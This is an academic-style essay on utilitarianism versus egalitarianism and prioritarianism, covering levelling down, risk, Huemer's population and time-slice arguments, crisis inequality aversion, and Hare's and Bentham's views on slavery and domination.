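People often accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a week of toothache. The pain is worth it because the same person gets the relief. John Rawls objected that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, where Bob may suffer the pain while Ann gets the relief, which does nothing to compensate him. Philosophers call this objection the separateness of persons.

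The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *The Justification of Equality*, is sympathetic to Rawls's conclusion but does not think the objection decisive. A utilitarian may hold her view because she thinks that more of what is good is better than less, whoever has it, and not because she treats society as one big person. The objection also doesn't establish what should replace the sum. If compensation is possible only within a life, a rule about distribution should compare whole lives rather than separate moments, but the rule could still be egalitarian or anti-egalitarian.

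Extreme inequality makes it harder to accept that only the total matters. A world where everyone has welfare 50 has the same total as an equally populous one where half the people have 100 and half have 0, but most people think the equal world is better. They might be thinking of the envy, conflict or domination that usually comes with such a gap. None of these can arise in Parfit's divided world, because its two halves are unaware of each other. Half the people there have 100 and half have 200, and Parfit compares this with a state in which everyone has 140. The unequal state has the higher average, 150, so anyone who still prefers the equal state must think either that inequality is bad in itself or that the people at 100 have a special claim.

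On a smaller scale, Nagel imagines having two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a city, where the second child would get special treatment and schooling, or to a suburb, where the first would have a pleasant outdoor life. He stipulates that the suburb would benefit the first child substantially more than the city would benefit the second, who would only become less miserable. A utilitarian parent should therefore choose the suburb. Nagel thinks helping the second child is more urgent, although he allows that other considerations may outweigh this urgency.

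### Whether people confuse welfare with money

Utilitarians reply that these intuitions are about resources. In ordinary life, giving something to the worse off usually does more good than giving it to the better off, so people learn to favour even distributions. They keep favouring them when a philosopher stipulates that the units are welfare, even though a unit of welfare does the same amount of good whoever receives it.

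Joshua Greene and Baron (2001) tested this explanation in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*. In two studies, participants judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were. As expected, their judgements showed declining marginal utility. They also judged distributions of utility ratings. These ratings already allowed for the decline because they rose more slowly at higher levels of money or life expectancy, so an extra point should have mattered equally wherever it fell. But participants discounted points at the top of the utility scale about as steeply as they discounted money or years of life. One experiment found the same pattern with gambles, where people were averse to risking utility as well as money. Greene and Baron concluded that people overextend a sensible rule of thumb, and that this may account for a classic objection to utilitarianism.

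The result about gambles helps utilitarians most. Fairness between people can't explain why someone is cautious with utility in a gamble, so the same caution about distributions may not come from a view about fairness either. Still, the participants may not have treated their ratings as equal steps in welfare. Someone who thinks the step from 10 to 20 matters more to a person than the step from 80 to 90 can favour the lower step without making a mistake. Some participants may also have held the considered view that the worse off have priority, which would lead to the same answers about distributions. The experiments give good reason to distrust quick reactions to numbers like 80 and 20, but they do less to undermine Nagel's case, which describes the children's lives without scoring them.

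### Two ways to repair the sum

One repair is to count inequality as bad in itself and weigh it against the total, which Parfit calls telic egalitarianism. The other is prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the badly off regardless of how others are doing. Parfit compares being badly off to being at a high altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody else existed.

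Egalitarianism and prioritarianism both support the Pigou-Dalton principle and would often lead to the same choices. To tell which view Nagel holds, we can ask whether the parent in his example would have just as urgent a reason to help the second child if that child had no healthier sibling. Parfit suspects that Nagel would say yes, which would make him a prioritarian who sometimes uses the language of equality.

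The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, thinks prioritarians leave out something egalitarians care about. Suppose some people have a welfare level of 20 and others 10, and everyone's welfare then rises a hundredfold, to 2,000 and 1,000. The change is an improvement overall, but an egalitarian can regret that the gap has grown from 10 to 1,000, while a prioritarian has nothing to regret. For Temkin, inequality is bad when it is unfair, and it is unfair if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own.

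### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be good in some respect, even when nobody benefits. This implication is the basis of what Parfit calls the levelling-down objection. Suppose half of all people are blind. Parfit thinks it could be right to give one eye from each sighted newborn to a blind twin, because this would greatly help the blind. But a telic egalitarian who objects to natural inequalities must also see something good in blinding the sighted and leaving the eyes unused. She can add that this would be terrible overall, but Parfit objects that it would not be good in any way.

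Some egalitarians reply that only overall verdicts matter and that theirs are sensible. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply because a moral theory also includes claims about which facts can make an outcome better, and we should reject a theory if those claims are implausible. Egalitarians can also avoid the objection by treating equality as a matter of how we ought to treat people, not of how good outcomes are. They can then say that the worse off have a claim to be raised up but no claim that others be brought down. But this view gives them no objection to the divided world, because nobody in it has treated anyone unjustly.

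Temkin defends telic egalitarianism by attacking an idea that he thinks gives the objection its force, which he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, a difference between two situations can make one of them better or worse in some respect only if it is good or bad for somebody. One of his counterexamples, adapted from Parfit, is about a generation that can have children now and use up its resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If it waits, different children will be born, with better lives. Having children now isn't worse for anyone, since the parents enjoy themselves and the children they have would otherwise never exist, but most people still think waiting is better.

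Temkin's other counterexample is an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints, but both groups fare better than they would if everyone got what they deserved. This is worse for nobody, but Temkin thinks it is worse in one respect because it is unjust. John Broome replied that suffering an injustice is itself bad for the saints. Temkin answers that the saints may be unaware of the sinners, and that an afterlife containing only sinners, all living in luxury, would still be unjust even though the injustice would harm no one.

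These cases support equality less strongly than they seem to. The case of the two generations shows that we sometimes have to compare the welfare of different possible people, and a utilitarian can do that by adding up their welfare. A utilitarian can also deny that the sinners' happiness is bad in any respect, apart from its effects on how people behave. And Parfit can object to levelling down directly, without relying on the Slogan or any other general principle. Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, though far worse overall. His view is consistent, but those who find this implication incredible will look for another way to correct the utilitarian sum of welfare.

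Prioritarianism is the obvious candidate, since prioritarians see nothing good in a loss that benefits nobody. Temkin borrows an argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson to show that they too have to give up part of the idea behind the Slogan. They think a benefit to a worse-off person improves the world more than an equal benefit to a better-off person, so they don't measure improvement only by how much people benefit. That is true, but it is a smaller departure, because prioritarians never count a change as good in any respect unless somebody gains from it.

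### A gamble that is better for everyone

Prioritarians have more trouble with risk. As the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem showed, the square-root rule favours a sure 46 for everybody over an even chance of 80 or 20, although the gamble gives each person a higher expected welfare. The difficulty arises even if only one person exists. Suppose Ann lives alone on an island and a visiting doctor can give her one of two treatments. One will certainly leave her at 46, and the other has an even chance of leaving her at 80 or at 20. If expected welfare is the right measure of her interests, the risky treatment is better for her by four units, but a doctor who follows the square-root rule will still choose the safe one.

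The choice affects no one else, so the doctor can't be protecting one person from a loss for another's benefit. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2009 that prioritarians therefore ignore the separateness of persons, as Rawls accused utilitarians of doing. Prioritarians balance good and bad prospects within one life as though these belonged to different people. An egalitarian can choose the risky treatment, since one person can't be unequal to herself. She can also accept a gamble for a whole population if one coin toss leaves everyone at 80 or everyone at 20.

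A prioritarian could apply her formula to people's expected welfare instead of to what they end up with. She would then choose the risky treatment for Ann, but with two people she could choose a gamble that she already knows she will regret. Suppose a coin toss gives Ann 80 and Bob 20 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each expects 50, so she prefers the toss to a sure 46 for both. Yet whichever way the coin lands, one of them will have 80 and the other 20, which she thinks is worse than 46 each.

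The prioritarian could instead deny that people should be neutral about risks to their own welfare. If the safe treatment is better for Ann, the doctor has done nothing odd. But then the prioritarian is ranking societies by adding up how good their prospects are for each person, and she disagrees with the utilitarian about how to measure this, not about distribution. I would not call the objection fatal, because some people will accept that a possible life at 20 deserves extra weight even in Ann's case.

 

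### A tiny gain for the worst off

Maximin avoids levelling down in one sense, since it never ranks a society higher merely because the better off have lost something. But it allows almost any loss to the better off for a small gain to the worst off. Suppose Bob has 20 and 999 other people have 80, and a policy would raise Bob to 20.1 and lower everyone else to 21. The total would fall from 79,940 to about 20,999, yet the policy is still better by maximin. Rawls applies the rule only to basic institutions and whole social classes, which makes such cases rarer but doesn't make the verdict more attractive.

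Nagel also finds absolute priority for the worst off implausible. He suggests comparing people in pairs and asking whose claim is more urgent. On his view, a large improvement for someone better off sometimes counts for more than a tiny one for someone worse off. The policy fails this test because each of the 999 people would lose 59 units so that Bob could gain a tenth of a unit.

Pairwise comparison has its own problem, because it ignores how many people are affected. Suppose Bob, at welfare level 20, could gain 15 units, but only if everyone in a group at level 40 lost 14. If Bob's claim is more urgent than that of any one member of the group, he wins whether the group has one member or a million. Nagel admits that he finds this very hard to believe when both sides face serious hardship. If numbers count as well as urgency, the natural rule is prioritarianism, which weights each benefit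 by its urgency and adds up the results.

### Huemer's three worlds

The philosopher Michael Huemer has tried to show that we should not repair the sum at all. Huemer (2012), in *Against Equality and Priority*, compares three imaginary worlds:

| World | First million people | Second million people | Total, in millions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | never exist | 101 | 101 |
| A+ | 102 | 1 | 103 | 51.5 |
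| B | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

A life at 1 is barely worth living, but it is worth living. The argument has three premises:

1. A+ is better than A. The first million are better off in A+, and the second million have lives they would be glad to have. Huemer derives this from a principle that, other things equal, a world is better if its total is higher and everyone who would exist in either world would prefer it out of informed self-interest.
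2. A is better than B. Neither world has any inequality, and A has both the higher total and the higher average.
3. "Better than" is transitive. A world that is better than A must also be better than any world that is worse than A.

It follows that A+ is better than B. The two worlds contain the same people, but A+ has far more inequality and a total only 3% higher. Egalitarians and most prioritarians would prefer B. Huemer could make A+'s advantage in the total as small as he liked by choosing closer numbers, so the argument would let equality matter only as a tie-breaker between equal totals.

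The conclusion is about a fixed population, but the argument for it relies on A, which has half as many people as the other two worlds. The first two premises therefore both depend on how we compare populations of different sizes. The table shows where different views disagree with Huemer.

| View | Is A+ better than A? | Is A better than B? | Is A+ better than B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
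| Average utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes |
| Utilitarianism that counts only welfare above or below a critical level of 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum of square roots | Yes | No | No |
| Average of square roots | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarianism that objects to inequality only within a fixed population | Yes | Yes | No |

An egalitarian who objects to inequality whatever the population can reject the first premise, because adding the extra people in A+ creates inequality. Huemer replies that the egalitarian can't assume the value of equality, since that is what the argument is about, and needs an independent reason to doubt the premise. But average utilitarians and believers in a critical level already have such reasons, without any special concern for equality. They don't think that adding people with lives barely worth living makes a world better, even if the people already there gain a little.

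The egalitarian in the last row of the table thinks it is silly to address inequality by wishing the poor had never been born, so she accepts the first premise. She does not object to the second either, because both worlds are perfectly equal. If she still prefers B to A+, she must deny that "better than" is transitive, as Temkin has done on egalitarian grounds. Huemer answers with a money pump. Someone who prefers B to A+, A to B and A+ to A would pay a little for each swap and end up back where she started with less money.

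A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of people's welfare rejects the second premise, since two lives at 50 score about 14.1 and one life at 101 scores about 10. Awkwardly, she should also prefer two million people at 26 to one million at 101, although the larger population has only about half the total welfare. She can avoid this by averaging the square roots, but then she must reject the first premise.

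Huemer argues that his premises deserve more trust because people of all political views find them plausible, whereas the left finds equality much more attractive than the right does. This is a reason for caution about egalitarian intuitions. But people's intuitions about population size conflict so badly that they are a poor foundation for conclusions about distribution among people who exist in any case. The argument does show that anyone who accepts all three premises, as a total utilitarian does, can use equality or priority only to break ties.

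### Dividing lives into periods

An earlier argument needs no change in population. Huemer (2003), in *Non-Egalitarianism*, imagines worlds with the same two people, whose lives have two equal halves:

| World | Ann, first half | Ann, second half | Bob, first half | Bob, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 60 |

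The first three worlds have the same total. An egalitarian thinks World 1 is better than World 3, where Ann is better off than Bob throughout. Huemer argues that they are equally good:

1. World 1 is as good as World 2. Ann and Bob each have the same lifetime welfare in both, and it doesn't matter how a person's welfare is spread over her life.
2. The first half of World 2 is as good as the first half of World 3, because they are identical.
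3. The two halves of World 3 are equally good, for the same reason.
4. The two halves of World 2 are equally good, because they differ only in which person has 100 and which has 50.
5. So the second half of World 2 is as good as the second half of World 3.
6. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its halves.
7. So World 2 is as good as World 3, and World 1 is as good as World 3.

If this argument works, it rules out even Sidgwick's tie-breaker. Some egalitarians can reject its first step because they measure inequality at each moment, and by that standard World 2 is as unequal as World 3. Huemer replies with an example from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. If you and I have dentist's appointments half an hour apart, this view gives us a reason to reschedule so that we suffer at the same time, which seems absurd. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to people's bad moments would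 also reject the first step, since World 2 has such moments and World 1 has none. The same reasoning led the doctor to choose the safe treatment for Ann, and it is open to the same complaint that it treats one life as if it were several.

The more natural response is to reject the sixth step. An egalitarian who compares whole lives thinks the second half of World 2 makes up for the first, while the second half of World 3 makes things worse. So she can't find the value of a world by judging each half separately and adding the results. A prioritarian who applies her formula to lifetime welfare must say the same.

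Huemer grants that egalitarians will resist here, and uses World 4 to show the problem this creates for them. World 4 is World 3 with ten extra units for Bob in the second half. Its total is slightly higher than World 2's, but an egalitarian may still prefer World 2, where the two lives go equally well. Suppose the first half is over, with Ann at 100 and Bob at 50, and someone must choose the second half. Considered alone, a second half with Ann at 100 and Bob at 60 is better than one with Ann at 50 and Bob at 100, since it has a higher total and a slightly smaller gap. World 4 therefore has the better future, even though this egalitarian thinks World 2 has the better history as a whole. An egalitarian who sometimes chooses the best future and sometimes the best history will give different answers to the same question.

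An egalitarian can avoid this inconsistency by always choosing the best history. Huemer admits this, and objects only that choosing the best future seems equally reasonable. But people who take turns don't find it reasonable. If Ann has had the better bedroom for a year, Bob's claim to it next year depends on what has already happened. An egalitarian who cares about whole lives should expect to need information about the past, so Huemer's argument gives her little reason to change her mind.

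### Inequality aversion in a crisis

All these rules treat inequality the same way whether a society is rich in welfare or close to disaster. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, question this, using hospitals as a counterexample. Doctors normally tend to treat the sickest patients first, but when ventilators run short in a pandemic, guidelines give priority to the patients most likely to survive.

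A planner might try to copy this by using maximin when welfare is above some threshold and the sum when it is below, in a crisis. Suppose a ventilator doubles a patient's chance of survival, from 10% to 20% for a weak patient or from 50% to 100% for a strong one. If the strong patient gets the only ventilator, the average chance is 55%. If the weak patient gets it, the lowest chance is 20%. With a threshold of 40%, a planner who assumes there is a crisis uses the sum, helps the strong patient and scores 55%, which means there was no crisis. If she assumes there is no crisis, she uses maximin, helps the weak patient and scores 20%, which means there was one.

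To avoid this circle, Echenique and colleagues require the planner's attitude to inequality to match the score it produces. In their simplest version, the score v satisfies

v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum.

When v is close to 0 the score is nearly the average, and when v is close to 1 it is nearly the minimum. Solving for v gives

v = average / (1 + average − minimum).

Suppose 30% of patients are weak. With ventilators for 90% of patients, treating the weak first scores about 0.470 and treating the strong first about 0.455, so the weak get priority. With ventilators for only 20%, under either policy some weak patients go untreated and the minimum is 10%. Treating the strong first then scores higher, at about 0.348 versus 0.308.

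The central axiom behind this family of rules is that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it remains better when everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion. Echenique and colleagues prove that this axiom and some more technical ones hold exactly when a planner cares more about the worst off as welfare rises. They also work out the opposite case, in which the planner cares most about the worst off when welfare is low, and connect it with governments that respond to a crisis by shifting education spending towards vulnerable pupils. In an extreme version of this case, the planner follows maximin until everyone reaches a decent minimum and then maximises the sum.

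The mathematics allows both patterns, so we can't use it to decide which is right. Hospital practice doesn't show that the value of equality changes in a crisis, either. When ventilators are plentiful, treating the sickest first may only make others wait, but when ventilators are scarce, it leads to more deaths. A utilitarian can recommend the usual rule in the first situation and the emergency rule in the second without changing her formula.

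### What each choice costs

Hardly anyone wants equal welfare no matter how much the total falls. The realistic alternative to judging by total welfare alone is a rule that gives some extra weight to equality or to the worse off. A person who gives them no extra weight must say that nothing is lost if ten units of welfare move from Bob, who has 20, to Ann, who has 80, and that a world where half the people have nothing worth having can be as good as one where everyone lives tolerably well. She can attribute her discomfort with these conclusions to a habit learned from dealing with money, and Greene and Baron's experiments give her some support, but many people will still feel it after thinking carefully about the difference between money and welfare.

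She gives up less in practice than this suggests, because she can still favour redistributing income whenever that raises total welfare. Parfit points out that utilitarians and egalitarians both reject the view that the talented or lucky have a moral claim to whatever they gain. The two sides disagree mainly about people who are badly off and hard to help, such as the second child in Nagel's family.

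Someone who still cares about equal welfare can give that child priority, but somebody else will lose more welfare than the child gains. In the choice between everyone at 45 and a split of 80 and 20, she may take 35 units from each better-off person to give 25 to a worse-off one. She also has to accept one of two theoretical difficulties. If she objects to inequality itself, she must see something good in levelling down, and if she instead gives priority to the worse off, she must sometimes refuse a risk on a person's behalf that would be in that person's interest to take.

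## Equal standing: slavery and domination in a happy society

A list of welfare levels does not show who gives orders to whom. Relational egalitarians think this omission is serious because they care about equal standing, regardless of how much money or happiness each person has. Elizabeth Anderson wrote in 1999 that egalitarians should try "to create a community in which people stand in relations of equality to others" (quoted by Venkatesh). Samuel Scheffler defended a similar view in *What Is Egalitarianism?* (2003).

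Anderson illustrated the difference with an imaginary government office that compensates people for bad luck in their talents or looks. With each cheque, it encloses a letter explaining how untalented or ugly the recipient is. The cheques may make resources more equal, but the office also officially tells people they are inferior. Relational egalitarians need not object to all commands. A ship's captain can give orders in a storm without having the kind of superiority they oppose, as long as the crew can hold her to account afterwards and leave at the end of the voyage.

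A slaveholder owns and commands other people, and usually holds them in contempt. A utilitarian can condemn slavery only for its effects on welfare, so critics ask what she would think of slavery that made people happier.

### Hare's two islands

The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare, who had worked as a forced labourer while a prisoner of the Japanese, took up this challenge in *What Is Wrong with Slavery* (1979). *Slaves and Citizens* (1985), a reply to Hare, summarises his example. In the imaginary land of Juba, a benevolent elite manages slave plantations for the good of all, without cruel or unusual punishments. The people of the neighbouring island of Camaica are free but poor because their government is inefficient, and they regularly try to become slaves in Juba.

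Hare defined slavery as a legal condition. A slave's rights, if she has any, depend entirely on laws she had no part in making, and she cannot appeal against her owner. The Jubans are therefore slaves even though they are well fed and kindly treated. Hare accepted that in circumstances like these it would be right not to abolish slavery.

Juba and Camaica differ in how well their governments work as well as in whether they allow slavery, so the example supports slavery less than it first appears to. Suppose Camaicans have welfare 15 and Juban slaves have 40, but the slaves would have 45 if they were freed and the same able people ran the plantations. Slavery in Juba would then be a mistake by utilitarian standards, however many Camaicans volunteered for it to escape poverty. Hare's conclusion holds only if this third arrangement is impossible, perhaps because the plantations would fail without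 compulsion.

### Everyday rules and critical thinking

Hare thought such a society very unlikely. Given human nature, masters would probably not treat slaves humanely for long, and owning people would gradually corrupt the masters' moral sense until any advantages of the system disappeared. He concluded that slavery is wrong because in practice it would generally increase misery, not because it violates fundamental human rights.

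This sounds like a weak defence, since it seems to leave each society free to decide whether its own slavery is an exception. Hare answered by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people follow fairly simple principles that they have learned to feel strongly about, such as the principle that nobody may own another person. At the critical level, they choose between principles by considering the effects on everyone, with full information and no bias. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagined an "archangel" whose superhuman powers of thought would let it decide everything at the critical level. Human beings lack the knowledge, time and impartiality to do this, and will usually do more good by sticking to sound everyday principles.

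Suppose a thousand governments each become convinced that their own system of slavery benefits everyone. Ten are right, and keeping slavery adds 100 units of welfare in each of those countries. In each of the other 990, it reduces welfare by 100 units. A rule requiring all of them to abolish slavery gives up 1,000 units and saves 99,000. Letting each government judge its own case would lose most of this benefit, because masters who profit from slavery will find it easy to believe that their country is one of the ten exceptions.

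Hare could therefore approve of someone who is horrified by Juba and refuses to consider keeping slavery there. He would deny only that her horror is good evidence about Juba, because people acquire such reactions in a world where slavery causes misery. Greene and Baron explained people's reluctance to trade equal units of welfare in a similar way, though they had experiments and Hare relied on an argument.

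### Objections to Hare

One complaint is that Hare gets the right answer about real slavery for the wrong reason. A slave in Juba may object to being owned, and her master's kindness and the high total happiness seem beside the point. A note in *Slaves and Citizens* cites Tolkien's remark that bossing other people is the most improper job of any man, "even saints". A saintly master would avoid the cruelty and corruption that Hare feared, but the slave could still complain that nobody should have such power over her.

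Hare could reply that critical thinking would lead us to teach and enforce a right not to be a slave, and that he disagrees with his critics only about what justifies the right. This reply should reassure anyone who fears that a utilitarian government would leave people unprotected against slavery. But it does not help the Jubans, because Hare stipulated that slavery produces the best results in their case.

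John Rawls objected in 1958 that utilitarians give the slaveholder's gains some weight, even if they always find the slave's losses greater. He thought those gains should not count at all. Rosen (2005) describes how the political theorist Paul Kelly used a similar contrast against Jeremy Bentham. On Rawls's theory, an institution that violates the principles of right "has no normative force", so people's interests in keeping it are irrelevant. A utilitarian who ignored the masters' gains would not be giving everyone's welfare equal weight. So Hare would have to count them, as a strict utilitarian has to count a sadist's pleasure, and rely on the slaves' losses being larger.

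Bernard Williams doubted that one person can think at both of Hare's levels. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that everyday moral convictions work because people regard certain things as wrong in themselves, whereas critical thinking would require them to see those convictions as useful devices. People can sometimes do both, as when a recovering alcoholic refuses every drink without deliberating, while knowing that on some evenings a single drink would do no harm. But this would not reassure a slave who wants others to see her as someone they cannot own, and not merely to distrust their own judgement about when owning her would be useful.

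The Camaican volunteers raise a different problem, because they want to be slaves and Hare was a preference utilitarian. John Stuart Mill otherwise wanted to let adults run their own lives, but he held that they may not sell themselves into slavery, since the principle of freedom cannot require that someone be free to give up her freedom. Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, argues that Mill and later writers who appeal to the value of freedom misunderstand the problem, because freedom is a means and not a central value in itself.

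Hare could accept that freedom is a means and still object to the sale. A Camaican who becomes a slave at 20 may want to leave at 30, and her later preferences count too. Any children born into slavery will not have chosen it. An ordinary job on the plantation would give her the same food and wages and let her leave if she changed her mind, so a utilitarian should prefer such jobs to slavery if Juba can offer them.

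### Bentham on slavery

Bentham had already tried to show that actual slavery fails the utilitarian test. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he defined a slave as a servant who is obliged for life to serve a master or whoever takes over the master's claim. He thought this lifelong obligation made other limits on the master's power hard to enforce. A master can gradually demand more and find excuses to torment anyone who refuses, while a slave who goes to court must afterwards live with the person she accused. The law can therefore punish only the worst abuses.

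Bentham appealed to people's choices to show that slavery makes slaves unhappy. "No one who is free is willing to become a slave", he wrote, and every slave wants to be free. Hare's Camaicans are free people who would be willing to become slaves, and Bentham believed there were no such people. Bentham's generalisation was too strong, since people have sold themselves into bondage during famines, but it is good evidence about slavery where the alternative is a tolerable free life.

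Bentham then compared the slaves' losses with the masters' gains. If each master had only one slave, he thought, the good and the evil might nearly balance. But masters own hundreds or thousands of slaves, so one person benefits while many suffer. If a master gains 50 units of welfare from owning 100 slaves and each slave loses 1, total welfare falls by 50.

This argument from numbers can favor slavery when many people share a few slaves. Suppose a town of 990 citizens owns ten slaves who do its most unpleasant work. If each citizen gains 1 unit and each slave loses 60, the citizens gain 990 and the slaves lose 600. Venkatesh considers the similar worry that utilitarianism would allow a majority to oppress a minority. He replies that the majority would have to benefit significantly, and that the majority does not often flourish in the societies that oppress minorities most. His reply is somewhat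 reassuring about large-scale racial oppression, but less convincing about the town, where each citizen needs to gain only a little.

Bentham also believed that free workers produce more than slaves, though economic historians have disputed this for the American South. A slave who works unusually hard only shows the master how much to demand in future, and she has little reason to save if the master or his agents can take her savings.

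Bentham wanted slavery to end, but he opposed immediate emancipation and proposed several gradual measures instead. Masters and slaves could agree on a price for freedom. He preferred this to a price fixed by law, because a master who opposed emancipation could keep his slaves too poor to pay it. Slaves would go free when an owner died without direct heirs, and at other inheritances a tenth might be freed by lot. He wanted families to be freed together. In a footnote, he worried that the lottery might tempt slaves to kill their masters, and suggested suspending it when a slave or an unknown person had killed the master.

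The lottery would have freed slaves very slowly. If estates passed to new owners every 25 years, about 66% would still be enslaved after a century, leaving aside births and other routes to freedom.

Kelly criticises Bentham for giving any weight to the masters' property. Rosen defends him with a letter Bentham published in the *Public Advertiser* in June 1789. According to a review quoted in Butterflies and Wheels' *Did he though?*, Bentham wanted the slave trade to end without compensation for the traders. On Rosen's reading, he favoured gradual emancipation to protect the slaves, who needed an economy that would give them subsistence and security rather than leave them even more at the mercy of their former masters.

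Bentham's concern for freed slaves was reasonable, as the treatment of many black Americans after 1865 showed, but he also wanted to protect owners' safety and fortunes. In the *Civil Code* he wrote that emancipation should be as advantageous to the master as possible. His best evidence weakens the case for delay. He reported that some Polish landowners had freed everyone on their vast estates at once, and that the land had become more valuable as a result. If that was typical, a faster emancipation could have benefited the slaves without ruining the owners.

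### The contented subordinate

Bentham's objections depend on slaves being unhappy or unproductive. Suppose instead that Ann owns Bob, treats him kindly and gives him work he enjoys. She could sell him tomorrow but never will. Bob has never known any other life and does not want to leave.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that someone in Bob's position is unfree even if his master never interferes with him. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will, without having to answer for it. Bob lacks this freedom because he can do as he likes only while Ann permits it. Robert Sparrow has applied the same idea to benevolent superintelligent machines.

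A utilitarian can count some of this as risk. If there is a 2% chance each year that Ann will die and an heir will treat Bob badly enough to lower his welfare by 50 units, his position reduces his expected welfare by one unit a year. Bentham's doubts about controlling masters by law suggest that such risks are usually much larger. But Pettit's objection remains even if the risk is zero, and a utilitarian can then account for it only if domination itself makes Bob's life go worse.

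According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Bob feels no worse for being owned, so on this view being owned does not reduce his welfare. Bentham, a hedonist himself, thought it absurd to tell someone who feels miserable that he should be happy because of how the sums come out. It would be equally absurd to tell Bob, who feels happy, that he should be miserable. Bentham even granted that the gap between slavery and liberty is much smaller for someone who is used to slavery and has never known anything better.

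On preference theories, welfare consists in getting what one wants, so a cheerful slave who still wants to be free suffers a loss that hedonism misses. Bob, however, wants to stay. Amartya Sen has warned that people in lasting deprivation learn to want only what they can get, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of how they are doing. One remedy is to ask what Bob would want if he knew what freedom was like. He might well choose to be free, but he might also try freedom and return to Ann, and then there would again be nothing wrong according to the theory. The remedy makes it harder to excuse domination on the grounds that people have got used to it, but it does not rule out every case.

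Objective-list theories hold that certain goods make a life better regardless of what the person feels or wants. If the list includes independence or equal relations with others, being owned makes Bob's life worse. Venkatesh points out that utilitarians can adopt such a theory, on which exploitation and marginalisation are bad for people apart from any effects on their health or mood.

Counting independence as part of welfare is the utilitarian's most direct way to object to Ann's power, but it treats independence as one good among others. Suppose being free of a master is worth 10 units, and Bob would get 52 units from everything else in a free life, for a total of 62. Belonging to Ann would then make him worse off if it gave him 60 units from other goods, but better off if it gave him 63. The utilitarian also needs a reason to choose 10 rather than 1 or 100. If she picks the number to guarantee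 that slavery is always worse, she has adopted the relational egalitarian's view and is only presenting it as a theory of welfare.

### Venkatesh's case for an egalitarian utilitarianism

Venkatesh thinks philosophers are wrong to contrast utilitarianism with egalitarianism. He first argues that egalitarians need not favour equal welfare. In his example, a wealthy and powerful man has regular migraines that stop him working and strain his relationships. The woman who cleans his office has a thousandth of his wealth and faces racial and gender discrimination, but her life is going better than his because she has good health, a loving family and a cheap hobby she enjoys.

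If equality meant equal welfare, cutting the cleaner's wages and letting the man keep the difference would be an improvement in one respect, and so would making her do extra chores for him without pay. Venkatesh thinks most people would reject this, partly because they care about equality. He says prioritarians have a similar problem, since they give a unit of welfare more weight when it goes to the man, who has less welfare.

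The example shows that movements for equality are mostly concerned with something other than welfare gaps, but not that utilitarians share this concern. Suppose the cleaner is good at relieving migraines, and an hour of her unpaid help each evening would raise the man's welfare by 5 units and lower hers by 2. Other things being equal, a utilitarian should favour making her do it. A relational egalitarian would object to his having that power over her, however much the treatment helped.

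Venkatesh next proposes that all egalitarian theories recognise reasons to prefer a more equal distribution of wealth. Some egalitarians value equal wealth in itself. Others want people to have equal freedom or opportunity, which large differences in wealth tend to undermine. Relational egalitarians care about wealth because it affects who can command or exclude whom. Utilitarians recognise such reasons too, because money does more good for poorer people and because, as research on relative income suggests, being poorer than others can itself be harmful.

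He presents this as a necessary condition for being an egalitarian, and it could not be a sufficient one. Someone who cared only about economic growth might also prefer more equal wealth if she believed that inequality reduces growth, but few people would call her an egalitarian. Venkatesh therefore needs a closer connection between utilitarianism and equality, which he finds by comparing it with Martin O'Neill's "non-intrinsic egalitarianism". O'Neill (2008) holds that unequal wealth is bad because of six things it tends to cause:

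1. basic needs that go unmet when they could have been met;
2. hierarchies of status;
3. the domination of one group by another;
4. a loss of self-respect among the poor;
5. servile and deferential behaviour;
6. damage to healthy fraternal relations.

People who are not egalitarians can also object to unmet needs, so O'Neill regards only the other five harms as distinctively egalitarian. He asks whether a society of equals would remain a society of equals after some misfortune. It would if everyone developed chronic pain, though they would be worse off, but not if servility spread. Despite the name of his theory, he thinks the five harms are bad in themselves, and unequal wealth is the only thing he condemns for its consequences.

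Utilitarians also condemn unequal wealth for its consequences. Venkatesh argues that the same five harms are among the main reasons inequality lowers welfare, since domination and low status cause stress and leave people with less control over their lives. He thinks the benefits to those on top are unlikely to make up for this, because the exploited usually outnumber the exploiters, as Bentham argued about slaves and masters, and because the rich also suffer from anxiety about status.

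O'Neill nevertheless calls utilitarianism only weakly egalitarian. He thinks his own view reliably favours equality because it is a "deep social fact" that people can avoid the five harms only by removing large inequalities. Venkatesh replies that utilitarians can rely on the same fact. He doubts that it holds strictly, because workplace democracy could give workers power and self-respect without changing the distribution of wealth, but this exception affects both theories equally.

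A utilitarian might still favour inequality when it raises total welfare. Venkatesh answers that any plausible egalitarian also cares about other things, such as suffering and freedom, and may therefore accept some inequality. He imagines a poor country that can industrialise rapidly only if wealth becomes less equal. If industrialising this way produces the greatest total welfare, it probably also reduces suffering or meets more needs, and O'Neill might approve of it too. Conversely, if a rich group and a poor group have never heard of each other, none of O'Neill's five harms can occur, but a utilitarian would still want to move wealth to the poor.

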